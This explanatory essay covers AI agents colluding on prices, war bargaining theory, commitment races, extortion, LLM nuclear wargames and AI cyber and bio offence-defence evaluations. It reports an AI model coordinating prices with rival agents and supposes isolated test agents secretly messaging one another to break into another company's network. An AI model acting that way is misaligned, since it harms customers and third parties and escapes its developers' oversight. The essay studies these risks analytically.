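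In an experiment by Fish and colleagues, two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, but they couldn't message each other. Their instructions told them to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. Prices rose above the competitive level under both sets of instructions tested, and profits came close to monopoly level under the set that stressed profit and didn't mention undercutting. When the researchers rewound the experiment and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, it set higher prices, so plans to avoid price wars seem to be part of why prices were high. In an August 2026 update to the paper, the researchers report that the results also hold with GPT-5.2.

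The effect is weaker in some other settings. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the instructions that had raised prices most, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the other instructions, the average price was below the competitive price.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers by telling "patient" agents to care about long-run profit and "short-sighted" ones to care about immediate profit.

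| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences between sellers often made cooperation harder, but a difference in model size didn't. The larger model led and the smaller one followed. So a market with many kinds of AI won't necessarily stay competitive.

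What the agents can see also affects the prices they set. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market where every customer buys from the cheapest seller, which usually drives prices down to cost. Agents that saw a full record of their rival's prices and chose a new price every round still kept prices high. Agents that saw only summaries of their own results, and changed their pricing plan every 25 or 50 rounds, ended up charging close to cost. In one run, an agent faced a simple program that raised its price after each sale and lowered it otherwise. The agent matched the program's price from the third round, and by round 21 both were charging the maximum.

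AI agents can also make explicit deals if they can talk to one another. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents at running simulated businesses, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the model later wrote that "my pricing coordination worked."

In the pricing experiments, the agents did roughly what their firms had asked, and customers paid higher prices as a result. An owner who wanted to obey the law might object to an explicit deal like Claude's, but would have less reason to object to high prices that nobody had agreed on. High prices are far from catastrophic. The experiments matter mainly because agents with separate owners found an arrangement that suited both owners, sometimes without communicating.

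### Larger groups of agents

The pricing experiments had at most five sellers, but agents might cooperate in far larger numbers. Suppose a developer tests a thousand agents that are meant to be isolated from one another, but several hundred find a way to exchange messages and together break into another company's computers, which nobody asked them to do.

An incident like this would be strong evidence that AI agents can organise themselves on a large scale, and that developers can't rely on plans to keep them apart. It would be much weaker evidence about aligned agents, because these agents would not be acting as their developer intended. Agents from one company that are taking the same test would also have fewer conflicting interests than agents working for rival firms. But an owner could use the same ability by ordering hundreds of obedient agents to work together against somebody else.

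### Stopping the harmful kind

Competition law would prohibit some of this cooperation. In the United States, rivals commit a crime if they agree to fix prices, but generally not if each keeps its prices high because it expects the others to do the same. AI agents that never communicate could therefore raise prices without forming what a court would call an agreement. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, has warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance," but companies may still struggle to explain what their model did.

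Changing agents' incentives seems to work better than warning them. Garra found that a warning in the instructions lowered prices but didn't remove the problem. When agents expected to pay damages that grew with the overcharge, prices fell close to the competitive level, and adding another active seller lowered them further. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors should examine how a firm has set up its agents as well as the model and the instructions. These results come from small simulated markets. In a real market, a regulator would find it much harder to calculate the competitive price.

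Governments catch cartels by offering a lighter penalty to the first member that confesses. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, a January 2026 paper, discusses how to adapt methods used against human collusion to AI. This offer may work between firms, since each firm's AI could report the others if doing so would benefit its owner. It would work less well inside a single company run by copies of one AI. Bostrom observed in his book *Superintelligence* that such a company would have no disgruntled employees to bribe into informing.

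Preventing all cooperation between AI systems would be a serious mistake, because people need much of it. In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) imagine AI agents arranging medical aid after an earthquake on behalf of a charity, two governments and a delivery company. If the agents quickly agree on flights and routes, they could save many lives. But they could also agree on a plan that suits both governments and the delivery company and leaves out a remote village. Banning the agents from talking would hurt the village too. The village would do better with its own agent in the negotiations and a rule that the others can't settle the plan without that agent.

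## Could AI make war and extortion more likely?

Sometimes two sides fail to make a deal that would leave both better off. War is the most destructive example. It kills people and destroys part of what the two sides want, so both would be better off agreeing beforehand to the settlement they expect the war to produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states don't always do this. His answer helps explain how AI could make war more or less likely.

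### The bargaining model of war

Suppose countries A and B both want a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side the equivalent of 0.1. A expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better for both of them than war. If A wins with probability p and the costs are c_A and c_B, this bargaining range runs from

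p − c_A to p + c_B.

Under the model's assumptions, the territory can be divided and neither leader enjoys gambling. Some peaceful split is then always better for both leaders than war, as long as war does some damage.

The less a war would harm each side, the narrower the range of deals both would accept. If robots replaced soldiers and the harm to each side fell to 0.02, A's share would have to be between 0.58 and 0.62. Fearon's model treats each country as a single decision-maker, but he thinks it matters a great deal in practice that leaders can start wars that harm other people rather than themselves. A leader with a robot army would face even less anger from soldiers' families.

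### Why bargaining fails

Countries keep military secrets, so they can disagree about who would win a war. Suppose A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and B thinks its own chance is 60%. If each expects a war to do it damage worth 10% of the disputed prize, A will insist on at least 70% of the prize and B on at least 50%, so no peaceful split can satisfy both. They could compare evidence, but each would gain by exaggerating its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's forces were much better than most Russian leaders believed. Russia had no reason to trust Japan's claims about them, and Japan could have ruined its plan by explaining how it expected to win.

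AI could make this problem worse, because software is harder to count than tanks or missiles. A country that demonstrated a new cyberweapon to impress its rival would also help the rival defend against it.

Even if both sides agree about who would win a war, they may not be able to trust each other to keep a deal. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first, but only 0.45 if B does, and each side's losses from fighting are worth 0.1 of the disputed territory. To prefer peace to attacking first, A needs at least 0.65 of the territory and B needs at least 0.45, which adds up to more than the whole. AI could create this kind of first-strike advantage if it made possible a surprise cyberattack that disabled most of an enemy's forces. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own, since the European powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before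 July 1914. He thinks they more often make other disputes harder to settle.

Finally, two sides may fight because what they want can't be divided. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would become king of Spain. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, because states can usually add money or other concessions to a deal, or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) goes further, arguing that a bargaining range exists even when the stakes are indivisible. The harder problem is getting the loser of a lottery to accept the result. Even world domination through AI, which might look indivisible, could be shared if two countries controlled the AI jointly and each trusted the other not to seize it later.

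### When power is about to shift

AI could cause a war most directly by changing each side's chance of winning. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1 each year. A's chance of winning a war is 0.6 this year, but better AI will raise it to 0.9 next year and keep it there for twenty years. The winner keeps the whole territory from then on, and the war leaves each side 0.1 worse off in every remaining year.

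If B fights now, it expects 0.3 a year for 21 years, or 6.3 in total. If it waits, A can give it the whole territory this year, worth 1. But from next year A expects 0.8 a year from fighting and won't accept less, so B can get at most 0.2 a year, or 4 over the remaining 20 years. Waiting is therefore worth at most 5, so B attacks.

Both sides would prefer a deal that gave B 0.4 every year. B would get 8.4 instead of 6.3, and A would get 12.6 instead of the 10.5 it expects from war. But A could break its promise next year, when B would be too weak to punish it. Fearon points out that B attacks because of the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack by A.

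The model assumes that the damage from war persists. Fearon instead counts the damage only once, which makes attacking look even better, with B expecting 8.3 from fighting and at most 3.1 from waiting. The example also assumes that both sides are sure about the shift, that they care about later years as much as this one, and that B has no way to stop the shift short of war.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If A's chance rose by only 0.015 a year, it would still reach 0.9 after twenty years. But A could keep the peace by giving B 0.6 this year and 0.03 less each year after that, and B would never do better by fighting. If the shift is sudden, A can't offer B enough in the single year before B becomes weak, and very fast AI progress is dangerous for the same reason.

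Experts disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which countries can't tell how close their rivals are to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. In the same volume, Miles Brundage expects speed to make companies and governments cut corners on safety. In the model, a sudden shift in power can cause war even without any uncertainty. Kreps's argument is therefore stronger if the leading countries reach AGI at about the same time than if one gets far ahead.

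### Would nuclear weapons prevent it?

A country rarely gains from a preventive war if its enemy can destroy its cities in return. If B lost 0.5 a year from war instead of 0.1, it would expect to lose more by fighting than it could win. Fearon argues in the 2025 volume that AGI is unlikely to remove this deterrent.

An attacker would have to destroy almost all of the defender's nuclear weapons on the first attempt, using a plan it could never fully test. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from other networks, or choose its moves at random. If missile defences became nearly perfect, the defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities, as traffickers do with drugs. An AI might also design a new weapon, but people would still have to build factories to make it and train an army to use it. Fearon concedes he has no answer if AGI could brainwash a country's leaders,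 though he doubts nuclear weapons would then be among the country's five biggest problems.

This is a good reason for nuclear powers not to panic about a rival's AI. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe. If they wrongly think a rival is about to escape retaliation, they may attack while they still can. Countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally don't have the protection of nuclear retaliation.

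### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A country could also try to stop the shift itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage its AI project. They could begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb its data centres. Each state would know this and hold back. The strategy also includes keeping advanced AI chips away from terrorists and staying competitive in AI.

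In the model, B no longer has to choose between a full war and a bad peace, which is an advantage. But MAIM requires B to recognise a dangerous project in time. Suppose 2% of large AI projects are bids for dominance, and B's spies flag 90% of these but also 5% of harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 18 dangerous ones and 49 harmless ones. If B attacked every flagged project, nearly three quarters of its attacks would hit harmless ones. A could then retaliate, believing that B had started a war for no reason.

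Mueller also notes that victims may not know who carried out a cyberattack or sabotage. This makes such attacks hard to deter by threatening retaliation, and a country could blame the wrong rival. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling, but recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled forces, whoever is ahead in the race.

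Well-protected data centres give a country less reason to fear sabotage, but they also make it harder for rivals to stop a bid for dominance without a larger attack. A country would probably need both to protect its data centres and to show rivals what it was doing.

### Commitment races

Two sides can also end up at war because each tries to gain an advantage by committing itself first. Kokotajlo (2019) illustrates this in *The "Commitment Races" problem* with the game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver notices in time, but if both do it, they crash.

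Suppose A and B would normally split their territory 0.6 to 0.4, but each can program its military AI to start a war unless its side gets 0.08 more. The table shows what each side gets, with A first.

| | B stays flexible | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| A commits | 0.68, 0.32 | War: 0.50, 0.30 |

By committing, A gains 0.08 if B is flexible and loses 0.02 if B has committed too. A should therefore commit unless it thinks B is more than 80% likely to do so, and the same is true for B. If they choose in secret and each commits with a probability of 80%, neither can do better by changing its plan, but both commit and go to war 64% of the time.

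A side that commits first, and makes sure the other knows, avoids that risk. Both sides therefore have a reason to commit quickly, perhaps before they have thought carefully about what to demand. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. When they meet years later, each thinks the other is a bully, and they fight.

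He thinks AI would make such commitments easier, because people can rarely bind themselves for life but can change an AI's code. A commenter on his post replied that sensible agents could remove the incentive to make them. If two people are dividing $10 and one demands $6, the other can accept with a probability slightly below five in six. The demand is then worth slightly less than $5 on average, which is no better than an equal split. Another commenter, who had worked on the problem since 2009, doubted that anyone knew how to turn this into a general rule. The refusals also leave both people with nothing about one time in six, and the two still have to agree on what is fair.

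*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed another remedy in April 2025. Within days its author found a possibly fatal flaw in it, but still thought it might stop a small conflict between two sides' demands from becoming a disaster. Two countries could also agree that if negotiations fail, their AIs will simulate a war and divide the territory according to the result. But the loser would have to accept the simulated defeat, which might be hard if it still had a real army.

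### Extortion

An extortionist threatens to do harm unless the victim pays, and carrying out the threat usually leaves the extortionist worse off too. Suppose a criminal demands a ransom from a hospital and would have to spend half that amount to carry out the threat. The criminal would have no reason to spend the money once the hospital had refused, so the hospital may decide not to pay. But if an AI will carry out the threat automatically, refusing is much more dangerous.

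Extortion is then profitable if more than a third of victims give in. If AI also cuts the cost of carrying out the threat from 5 to 0.5, it is profitable if more than about one in 21 gives in. An extortionist could use AI to threaten thousands of people at once and to find out what each of them fears losing. The same logic applies to states, which could threaten power grids or, with new weapons, whole populations.

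Victims could also use AI to resist extortion. If every hospital had an AI that refused every ransom demand, and criminals knew this, they would gain nothing by threatening hospitals. But patients may die if a criminal attacks a hospital to test whether it will pay. Victims also differ in how much they can bear to lose, so it would be hard to get all of them to refuse.

Kokotajlo acknowledges that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Victims have a reason to refuse demands, since giving in once may attract more extortionists, and many would-be extortionists fear retaliation. He worries that AI could weaken both restraints, because a large enough threat can outweigh any concern a victim has about getting a reputation for giving in, and some AI extortionists may be hard to punish.

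Intent alignment doesn't solve either problem, because an aligned AI will still make the threats and commitments its owner wants. In the power shift example, an honest adviser would tell B to attack. Better alignment could even give extortionists more things to threaten. A paperclip maximiser doesn't care if someone creates digital minds that suffer, but an AI that shares its users' concern for others might give up a great deal to prevent it.

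### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how AI models behave as leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six between each pair of models and one for each model against itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew.

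The table shows how often each model reached each level. Signalling means alerts and displays without firing a weapon, and tactical weapons are those meant for military targets in the disputed area.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Used tactical weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
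| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but in two games accidents turned its already extreme choices into all-out war. In 95% of games both sides used nuclear signalling, which is very different from both using nuclear weapons.

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of actions. This is worrying because the bargaining model depends on each side being willing to accept less than it wants. Payne also found that threats more often led the other side to escalate than to give way.

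Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its opponents had come to predict restraint, and some still did just before it attacked. Escalating under a deadline resembles B's decision to fight before it becomes too weak. However, Payne notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other details of those scenarios may have contributed.

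Simulated crises can reveal dangerous behaviour that simpler tests miss, such as a model that is cautious until it runs out of time. We can't use them to estimate how often a real crisis would lead to nuclear war. Nobody dies in the game, and because every game ended with a winner, the models may have had little reason to compromise. A real leader could also ignore the AI's advice. All three models are now fairly old, and newer ones may behave differently. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to decisions about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

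### Could AI help keep the peace?

AI could prevent some wars by helping countries agree on each side's chance of winning. In the earlier example, A and B couldn't make a deal because both were too confident. If both trusted a forecast that gave A a 60% chance of winning, they could again agree on any split between 0.5 and 0.7. Kreps expects AGI to improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings between states.

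Fearon is more cautious about forecasting, because wars between great powers are too rare to provide much data for checking predictions. Better forecasts also don't help when the problem is a coming shift in power. If an AI convinces a state that its rival will soon be much stronger, that state may start a war it would not otherwise have considered.

An AI mediator could ask each side privately for the worst deal it would accept and reveal only whether the two answers overlapped. This would let both sides explore a compromise without looking weak, but they would still have a reason to lie. If A could accept 0.5 but claims to need 0.65, and B could let A have 0.7 but claims that 0.6 is its limit, the mediator will report that no deal is possible.

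AI advisers could also help leaders understand a crisis quickly, but this may not make up for the time lost if events move faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that at ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to an ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

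Verification could help more when countries can't trust each other's promises. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the 2025 volume, think ordinary arms control is poorly suited to AI, because civilian and military systems can be almost identical and inspectors would have to see valuable secrets to tell them apart. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance by requiring separate hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing access to large markets.

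That would help countries see what their rivals' armies were using, but a civilian system could still cause a large shift in power. A verified limit on how fast the most capable systems improve would address that more directly. A could still overtake B, but if the limit spread the change over twenty years instead of one, A would have time to make the concessions that keep B from attacking.

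## Could attackers gain more from AI than defenders?

A treaty between states would do little to stop a small group that wanted to kill as many people as possible. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, hoping to bring about the end of the world. The attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. The cult had a motive to kill far more people but lacked the skill. An obedient AI could give the next such group some of that skill, though it could also help everyone else defend themselves.

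### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance compares what an attacker must spend to do harm with what a defender must spend to prevent it. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) measures it by dividing the defender's spending by the least an attacker must spend to expect a given level of success. If a bank spends $10 million on security and thieves need $2 million to break in, the ratio is 5. A higher ratio means that attack is easier.

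Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders depends on the kind of attack. In a cyberattack, the attacker may need only one flaw, while the defender has to guard against all of them. But a software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of users within hours.

A disease spreads without further effort from the attacker, and nobody can repair human bodies as quickly as it can spread. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of COVID-19's omicron variant. Within 100 days of scientists detecting and sequencing it, about one in four Americans and one in two Europeans had caught it.

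Only a few companies have the most capable AI models, so defenders can concentrate their spending on protecting those few companies from theft. But a thief has to succeed only once, and the company can't take the stolen copy back.

### When both sides get better

AI will probably improve attack and defence at the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe model this for "zero days", which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and repairs D. If they search independently, the attacker can expect to have

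A × (N − D) / N

flaws left to use. With 100 flaws in total, the attacker ends up with 9 if each side finds 10, and with 25 if each finds 50. If each finds 90, the attacker is back to 9, and if they find all 100 it has none. Better tools therefore help attackers at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws, and help defenders later, when few flaws remain for the attacker alone.

The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that defenders repair every flaw as soon as they find it, which makes defence look easier than it is. But it also assumes that the two sides search independently, which makes defence look harder than it is. If both use similar AI models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap favours the defender.

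Defence doesn't always catch up with attack. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at every incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through, which is 2.5 out of 10 or 250 out of 1,000. More spending on both sides leaves the ship steadily worse off unless it can block every route to it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. People probably could not prepare a vaccine against every possible disease, so defenders may never catch up through vaccines. Clean indoor air and good masks protect against many airborne diseases at once. A country with enough of both might reach the point where further investment favours defence.

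### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball if anyone were able to make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Luckily, they require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

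His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing serious crimes.
- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
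- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

Attacks that do more damage can threaten civilisation even if they are harder to carry out. Bostrom imagines a technology that lets five semi-skilled people build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities might survive that. If the same five people could instead make a disease that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years. He also describes other vulnerabilities, such as technologies that reward states for striking first and experiments with a hidden danger.

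Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis is hard to test because "at some point" sets no deadline, and a century without disaster wouldn't refute it.

His general remedy is much stronger global governance and policing, including real-time surveillance of everyone. A dictator would need the same powers to stay in office permanently, so acting on the hypothesis could cause a different catastrophe even if it is true. His narrower suggestions seem much safer. Governments could require background checks in some biology laboratories, and a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA so that customers don't need their own machines to make it.

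### A thousand people with a small chance each

Suppose 1,000 people or groups each have a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If their chances are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe that year is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000,

or about 9.5%. Over ten years it is about 63%. The table shows how the yearly figure changes if fewer people have access, or if better defence cuts each one's chance of success by a factor of ten.

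| People or groups with access | One in 10,000 each | One in 100,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.5% |

Cutting access by a factor of ten therefore does as much good as cutting everyone's chance of success by ten.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the training and equipment to create new pathogens. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be a 95% chance of at least one every year. Even at one in 100,000 each, the chance of getting through ten years without one would be only 5%. The true average is therefore probably lower still. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to multiply both the number of capable people and the risk. But we can't assume the specialists' average would apply to newcomers, because most newcomers would be less skilled but also wouldn't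 have spent years working beside colleagues who might notice that something was wrong.

The calculation also assumes that each person's chance of success is independent of everyone else's. If they all rely on the same AI model, they may succeed or fail together. Suppose that the model is useless to them in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth it gives each of them a one in 1,000 chance. Each person's average chance is still one in 10,000. The yearly probability of at least one catastrophe falls from 9.5% to 6.3%, but the probability of two or more rises from 0.5% to 2.6%, and several at once would be much harder to recover from.

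An average also doesn't show how the risk is divided among people. If ten of the 1,000 account for nearly all of it, taking access away from 900 of the others barely reduces it. The chance of an attack would also change from year to year, because one successful attack could inspire imitators or lead to a crackdown.

### Cyberattack tests in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks. Attacking one of these networks, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10.

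AISI also estimates the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length was doubling every 8 months according to AISI's November 2025 estimate, and every 4.7 months according to its February 2026 estimate. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. The estimates for the newest models are very uncertain, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more and these models complete nearly all of them.

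AISI gave The Last Ones weak defences and planted a route into it. It then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models took control of the network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

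AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test. The network had automated protection but no people or AI responding to the attack, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable as a claim about the models' skill, since a larger budget or a human helper could improve the results. It is less convincing as a claim about how often the models would succeed against a company that responded to the attack.

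Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made a similar distinction in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

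Tests on real products show similar results. The security company Irregular gave models tasks that involved attacking current off-the-shelf software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on easy tasks rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on medium tasks from 15% to 30%. Attackers have also recently used AI in attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, according to The Jakarta Post.

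OpenAI has reached a similar judgement about its own models. As a precaution, in February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cyber capability. In September, it said in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level.

This is strong evidence that AI has become much better at attacking. It is weaker evidence that attackers gain more than defenders, because a simulated network doesn't improve its defences when a better AI model comes out. A more useful test would give both sides the same AI and see who wins. Another would check whether each new AI model still finds serious flaws in software that earlier ones have already checked. If each finds fewer than the last, defenders may be close to the point where Garfinkel and Dafoe's model begins to favour them.

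### Evidence on biological attacks

The best direct evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. It tested whether AI helped 153 novices with laboratory work and found no significant difference on the main outcome. This suggests that practical skill is still a serious obstacle for beginners, even when an AI can explain what to do.

But a trial of this size can easily miss a real effect. Suppose 10% of novices succeed without AI and 20% succeed with it. With about 76 people in each group, a trial would fail to detect this doubling more than half the time. Hong and colleagues also used models from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models.

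In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This doesn't contradict the trial, since Anthropic was describing a newer model and people with far more money and skill. But Anthropic chose the threshold and decided whether its own product had crossed it. An independent trial with experienced biologists would be more convincing, although researchers would have to use harmless substitutes and might not want to publish everything they found.

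### Stolen or deceived AI

Intent alignment can't prevent theft, and a stolen model that tries to do what its operator wants may start working for the thief. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can often undo this training. The developer also can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model.

Someone who steals a private AI model may not gain a very long lead, because similar models soon become free to download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models that anyone can download with those that companies keep private. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as the best private models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it was nearly seven months behind. A long run with GLM-5.2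 cost an estimated $46, compared with $85 for the older Claude models it matched. On these figures, stealing the best model would save an attacker roughly half a year of waiting. But AISI warns that open models may not match the recent jump in capability as quickly, which would make theft more valuable.

An aligned AI can also do harm if an outsider deceives it. Suppose an electricity company's AI receives a message that seems to come from the national grid operator, telling it to shut down several substations to prevent a fire. The AI shuts them down because it believes its employer would want this, so it is still aligned by Christiano's definition. The company would need a reliable way to check who sent a message and a rule that a person must confirm any dangerous action, since better alignment wouldn't help much.

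### What defenders have on their side

Developers can give defenders their best models first. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit Astra's most powerful cyber tools to a small group of testers. If open models are four to seven months behind, defenders have about that long to find and fix flaws before attackers can freely use similar tools. That may be enough time for a large software company, but probably not for a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years.

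Faster repair could make a large difference. Suppose people find 50 serious flaws in a company's software each year. If the company takes 30 days to repair each one, about four are unrepaired at any moment. If it takes six hours, the company has an unrepaired flaw only about 3% of the time. Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", and to disconnect old systems they can't repair or monitor.

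AI can do some of the defenders' work. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test of whether models could find security mistakes in the institute's own research platform. The UK government is also exploring how to use such models across its departments. *When AI leaves the lab*, an account of that work, cautions that tests in artificial environments provide only limited evidence about real use. Finding many flaws also may not help a small company that has nobody to repair them.

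In biology, defenders can also control physical materials. An AI can explain a procedure to millions of people, but it can't send them laboratory supplies. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check what customers order and who they are. If three independent checks each missed 20% of dangerous orders, together they would miss only 0.8%. But real checks often miss the same orders, and an attacker can look for a seller that doesn't check. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that benchtop machines could let people make DNA themselves and avoid screening. Controls on materials therefore work much better if they cover these machines and apply in every country.

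For these reasons, defenders probably have the best chance of catching up in cybersecurity, though the transition could be very damaging. Biological attack is more worrying. Fewer people can carry one out today, but if that changes, defenders can't fix the problem by sending out an update, as they can with software.

### From a severe attack to extinction

Even an attack that met Bostrom's threshold, with more than a billion deaths, would leave most people alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that each step from an attack to extinction or permanent collapse needs its own evidence. The harm has to spread widely, attempts to stop it have to fail, and people have to be unable to survive or rebuild. People live in many places and conditions, which makes it harder for one disaster to kill everyone.

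It would be particularly difficult to cause human extinction with a cyberattack. An attack could cut off electricity, water and food deliveries and kill many people, but survivors could repair or replace the machines. It would be more dangerous if it started a war or let someone steal a weapon. A disease could spread across the world by itself, but to cause extinction directly it would have to reach almost every isolated community and kill nearly everyone there.

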